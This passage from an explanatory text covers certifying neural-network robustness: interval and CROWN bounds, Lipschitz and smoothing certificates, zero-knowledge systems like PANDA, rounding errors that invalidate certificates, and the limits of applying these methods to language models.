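The simplest certificate follows a range of values through the network. Suppose an attacker may change each input of the small network by up to 1. At (20, 5), a then lies between 19 and 21, and b between 4 and 6. The calculation has three steps:

1. The value 2a − b lies between 2·19 − 6 = 32 and 2·21 − 4 = 38. ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
2. The value −a + 2b lies between −21 + 8 = −13 and −19 + 12 = −7. ReLU turns the whole range into 0.
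3. The score h₁ − h₂ therefore lies between 32 and 38.

The score is positive throughout, so every input in the range gets class A.

At (10, 9), h₁ lies between 8 and 14 and h₂ between 5 and 11. The lowest possible score is 8 − 11 = −3 and the highest is 14 − 5 = 9. This range includes negative scores, so the method issues no certificate. A certificate would be false, because (9, 10) scores −3 and gets class B.

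A prover can handle this calculation with the tools it uses for inference. Each layer needs one matrix product to find the midpoints of the ranges and another, using the absolute values of the weights, to find their half-widths. This takes about twice the arithmetic of running the network once.

The bounds above happen to be exact, because the same change (lowering a and raising b) makes h₁ as small as possible and h₂ as large as possible. Usually, different hidden values reach their worst cases at different inputs. Suppose a second network keeps the first layer but adds h₁ and h₂, and answers A if the sum is below 20. On (10, 5), h₁ is 15 and h₂ is 0, so the answer is A. With ε = 1, h₁ can reach 18 and h₂ can reach 3, so interval bounds allow a sum of 21 and can't certify the answer. But h₁ reaches 18 only at (11, 4), and h₂ reaches 3 only at (9, 6), so no single input gives 21. In a deep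 network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

### CROWN

CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. For the second network at (10, 5), it finds an upper bound on the sum as follows:

1. It bounds the values before each ReLU. Here z₁ = 2a − b lies between 12 and 18, and z₂ = −a + 2b lies between −3 and 3.
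2. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The first ReLU changes nothing on its range. For the second, the upper line joins the points (−3, 0) and (3, 3), so ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1.5.
3. It puts the upper line into the formula for the output, which gives sum ≤ z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1.5.
4. It replaces z₁ and z₂ with their formulas. The bound becomes (2a − b) + 0.5(−a + 2b) + 1.5 = 1.5a + 1.5, and b cancels out.
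5. It picks the worst input in the range, a = 11, which gives 18.

The sum stays below 20, so CROWN certifies class A.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats steps 3 and 4 for each layer until only the inputs remain. If a hidden value has a negative coefficient, an upper bound on the output needs the lower line for that value, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Step 2 also requires bounds for every earlier layer, so the method runs the whole procedure for each layer in turn, starting with the first. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³.

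CROWN can fail to certify a true claim, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the network isn't robust. Its lower bound for the same sum, a + b, uses the line ReLU(z₂) ≥ z₂ and is 13, whereas the true minimum is 13.5. If class A required a sum above 13.2, every nearby input would get class A, but CROWN couldn't prove it.

### Other kinds of certificate

A *complete* method always settles the question, by either proving the claim or finding a counterexample. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every large network. One exact approach examines every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, since the network is linear within each. The small network has at most four combinations, but a layer of 1,024 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰²⁴.

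*Randomized smoothing* works like the smoothing described earlier, but takes a majority vote instead of averaging the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the result is stable for every change of length up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The company has to estimate p from samples. If σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, it can be 99.9% confident that p is above 99.3%, which certifies stability for changes of length up to 1.23. If 100,000 copies agree, that length rises only to about 1.9. A zero-knowledge version would have to cover all of these runs, and the company would also have to prove that it hadn't chosen the noise to get a favorable result.

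A third approach bounds how fast the output can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. The small network's score has L = 3√2, or about 4.24. At (10, 9), where the score is 3, no change shorter than 3/4.24 = 0.71 can bring the score to zero, and this is exactly the distance to the nearest input where the answer changes. At (20, 5), the same formula gives a bound of 8.2, while the true distance is 10.6.

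Once L is known, this certificate needs only one run of the network. But for ordinary networks, the easily computed value of L is usually far too large to be useful, so researchers build and train networks that keep it small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, did this for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, but did not hide the weights. CROWN has the advantage of working on networks that were not designed for certification.

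### PANDA

*Certified but Private* combines CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs in a system called PANDA. The company and the customer first agree on the input, ε, the architecture and the claim, for example that no other digit scores higher than 7 anywhere in the range. The company then proves the claim in these steps:

1. It runs CROWN on a whole-number copy of the network, outside the proof, and keeps every intermediate value.
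2. It commits to the weights and to all of these values.
3. It proves that the matrix products are correct.
4. It uses lookup arguments to prove that it separated positive from negative coefficients correctly and kept within the rounding rules.
5. It proves that each pair of lines encloses its activation function.
6. It proves that the final bound satisfies the claim.

The range includes the original input, so proving that 7 scores higher than every other digit across the range also proves that the model outputs 7 for that input. The customer doesn't need a separate proof of inference.

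#### Checking a line at four points

Step 5 doesn't have to show how the company found the lines, because a line is valid as long as it stays on the correct side of the curve. This helps with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, for which CROWN finds the lines by an iterative search that would take a lot of work to prove. A poor choice of line only loosens the final bound, so it can't help the company cheat.

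The range contains infinitely many points, so they can't all be checked one by one, and checking only the two ends is not enough. Suppose a prover offers the line 0.8z + 0.05 as an upper bound for tanh between −1 and 1. The line is above tanh at both ends, with −0.75 against −0.76 at z = −1 and 0.85 against 0.76 at z = 1. But at z = 0.481 the line is at 0.435 and tanh is at 0.447, so the bound is invalid.

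The gap between a line and a smooth curve can be smallest only at an end of the range or where both have the same slope. The slope of tanh rises to a maximum at zero and then falls, so it can equal the line's slope at no more than two points, which here are −0.48 and 0.48. Checking the gap at these two points and at the two ends is therefore enough for the whole range.

One of the equal-slope points may lie outside the range, where the line needn't be valid. If the company said which points it could skip, it would reveal something about the range and therefore about the weights. PANDA avoids this for upper lines by always checking the left point and requiring, for the right point z₂, that

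(u − z₂)·(line at z₂ − curve at z₂) ≥ 0

where u is the upper end of the range. If z₂ lies inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the line can't be below the curve. If z₂ lies beyond u, the first factor is negative, and with CROWN's choice of line the second is never positive. The customer sees the same check either way.

ReLU needs less work because it consists of two straight pieces. The prover shows that the upper line meets ReLU at both ends of the range, and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1.

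#### What the proofs cost

PANDA's developers tested it on one processor core, mostly with networks that read handwritten digits. The largest have 2.9 million parameters.

| Network | Activation | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons wide | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| 3 layers, 1,024 wide | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
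| 4 layers, 1,024 wide | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 wide | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 wide | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

On the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, proving takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN. Lookup arguments take up most of the proving time. In one detailed measurement of a three-layer ReLU network, they took 66 of 107 seconds.

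Checking a proof also takes 20 to 50 times as long as running CROWN. A customer who had the weights could compute the certificate in under half a second instead of spending ten seconds checking the proof, so PANDA saves the customer no work and is useful only for keeping the weights secret. But the code that produced these figures leaves out the random masking that makes a proof zero-knowledge, and its developers warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They estimate that masking would increase the proving time by only a small constant factor, which is plausible because other proof systems have added it with little extra computation.

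Even with masking, PANDA reveals the architecture and the size of each layer. A company could disguise these by adding dummy layers and weights, but this would make the proof slower.

### FairProof and Azkaban

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, uses robustness to prove fairness. For example, a lender may want to show an applicant that gender didn't affect the decision. The lender sets the gender to each possible value in turn, works out how far the applicant's other details can change before the decision changes, and reports the smallest of these distances.

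FairProof finds that distance by searching through regions in which the same ReLUs stay active, so the network is linear within each one. The search starts in the applicant's region and moves outward through neighbouring regions until it reaches a place where the decision changes. Proving the exact distance to each border would take a lot of computation, so the lender proves a slightly smaller distance that is easier to calculate. The applicant also learns how many borders the search examined.

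For a set of German loan applications, Yadav and colleagues needed 1.17 minutes on average for each certificate, which took up only 43.5 kB. But before serving any customers, the lender has to prepare data for every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The networks they tested had about 100 parameters and two hidden layers with at most eight neurons each.

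The PANDA paper compares both systems on one of these networks. FairProof took 66 seconds to prove its result and PANDA took 35, but FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller and much faster to check. On a digit network with 20 hidden neurons, FairProof's preparation took 32 minutes. Four of five proofs then failed to finish within an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GB. These tests used a reimplementation of FairProof's preparation code because the original was never public. The original might have been somewhat faster, but the exponential growth would remain.

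Proofs about fairness can cover larger networks if they make a less specific claim. *FairZK* (2025) derives a general bound on unfairness from the weights and summary statistics about the inputs, and proves it for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Part of the proof concerns the *spectral norm* of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Lipschitz certificates use the same quantity. A company with a network like LipNeXt might therefore prove a bound on L once and add a proof of inference for each answer, instead of running CROWN again for every input.

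Azkaban, another system from 2026, uses DeepZono instead of CROWN. DeepZono represents each value as a midpoint plus shared error terms. At (10, 9) with ε = 1, the inputs are 10 + e₁ and 9 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. The hidden values are then 11 + 2e₁ − e₂ and 8 − e₁ + 2e₂. Their sum is 19 + e₁ + e₂, which lies between 17 and 21, while interval bounds would give 13 to 25. According to *Certified but Private*, Azkaban takes longer than PANDA to produce a proof, and its proofs are much larger. But Azkaban provably accounts for rounding, whereas PANDA's developers only measured the effect of rounding.

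All these systems reveal the input to the company. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, hide it by having the customer and the company jointly compute the CROWN bounds on data that neither can read. Their method assumes that both follow the protocol, so it doesn't protect a customer from a company that cheats.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

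Rounding can make a robustness certificate invalid. Suppose PANDA's upper bound on another digit's lead over 7 is 0.004, and the prover multiplies it by 100 and stores the result as an integer. Rounding down gives 0, so the check that the lead is at most 0 would pass, although the other digit might beat 7 by up to 0.004. The prover should always round upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

In the main tests, PANDA's bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN by at most 6.3%, and PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN had certified. This shows that rounding rarely prevents the company from getting a valid certificate, but it doesn't rule out invalid ones. PANDA's developers say they haven't established that an accepted proof guarantees robustness even for the whole-number copy of the network, let alone for the floating-point original. Azkaban's interval analysis is one possible way to close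 this gap.

Rounding errors can also invalidate robustness certificates outside zero-knowledge systems. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images, and suggests calculating certificates using interval arithmetic with bounds that always enclose the exact result. This accounts for rounding in the certificate's calculation, but not for rounding when the network itself runs.

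Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolated this second source of error by testing a formally verified certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found certified inputs whose classification changed within the certified distance. These distances were tiny, between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. At commonly used distances, the search found no such failure for any test image.

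An adversary who controls the weights can make the failures much worse. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the large numbers leave too few digits to store small differences, as in the earlier example of 1,000 + 4 + 4.

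The altered model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and for 24 of those approved, the search found a nearby image that the model classified differently. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for clothing photographs and at least 370 for CIFAR-10. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the suspicious weights from the customer, so this attack would be useful to a dishonest company.

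Murray's remedy is to certify an input only if the winning class's lead exceeds L·ε plus a proven allowance for rounding at every input in the range. The stricter test still takes milliseconds, and it reduced certified accuracy only slightly for every model except the CIFAR-10 one.

Covering every machine a network might run on is harder. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently when they detect particular details of their environment, such as the order of additions. These networks misled every verifier in the paper's tests. A company can avoid the mismatch by serving exactly the whole-number model it certifies, as *Sable* does for inference, with a certificate that allows for each rounding step in that model.

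### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the bank's network confidently reads a 7 as a 1, the 1 can still be certified. As Brau and colleagues point out, certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the model runs.

The distance ε also covers only one kind of change. Shifting a photograph by a single pixel can alter many colour values by far more than ε, although a person would hardly notice. A new crop, a shadow and a different pen would each need a separate certificate.

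Each certificate applies to one input, so a company could show only the inputs that passed. Commit-sample-prove, the protocol for test scores described earlier, prevents this. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of images that it classifies correctly and that receive a certificate. If the certificates are sound, the true robust accuracy is at least this figure and at most the accuracy measured in a test with attacks. At 226 seconds per proof, certifying 1,000 digit images with PANDA's largest ReLU network would take about 63 hours on one core.

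CROWN certified nearly all the digits that PANDA's developers tried, but only 54 of 100 claims for a small network that sorts medical questions by risk and 3 of 100 for one that distinguishes human text from a robot's. These failures may reflect fragile networks, loose bounds or both, and CROWN's results don't show which.

### Could it work for language models?

PANDA's largest network has 2.9 million parameters, while FlashProve can prove inference for a model with 400 billion, nearly 140,000 times as many. CROWN's running time grows much faster with network size than inference time does. By the m²n³ formula, a network 16 times as wide and 30 times as deep would take 3.7 million times as long, or about 26 years on one core. A company could split the work across many machines, but the bounds would probably be too loose to certify anything after so many layers. Language models also use *attention*,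 which lets earlier tokens influence the current one. Attention multiplies uncertain values by one another, and Hu and colleagues left it out of LipNeXt because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

It's also unclear what a proof of robustness should claim for a language model. The model turns text into lists of numbers, so a developer could prove robustness for every list within ε of the original. But most of those lists correspond to no actual text. The range might also include a word with a different meaning, while a harmless rewording might fall far outside it.

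A developer could instead list the rewordings that should leave the answer unchanged. For the tenant who asked about ending a lease early, the developer might claim that the model answers "No" to every version of the question on the list. The company can prove inference for each version separately, so it needs no certificate. But if ten words in the question each have five substitutes, there are about 60 million versions, and proving them all at FlashProve's batch speed would take one GPU about 18 years. Someone also has to decide which versions belong on the list. A version that replaces "may" with "must" doesn't belong, because it changes the meaning of the question.
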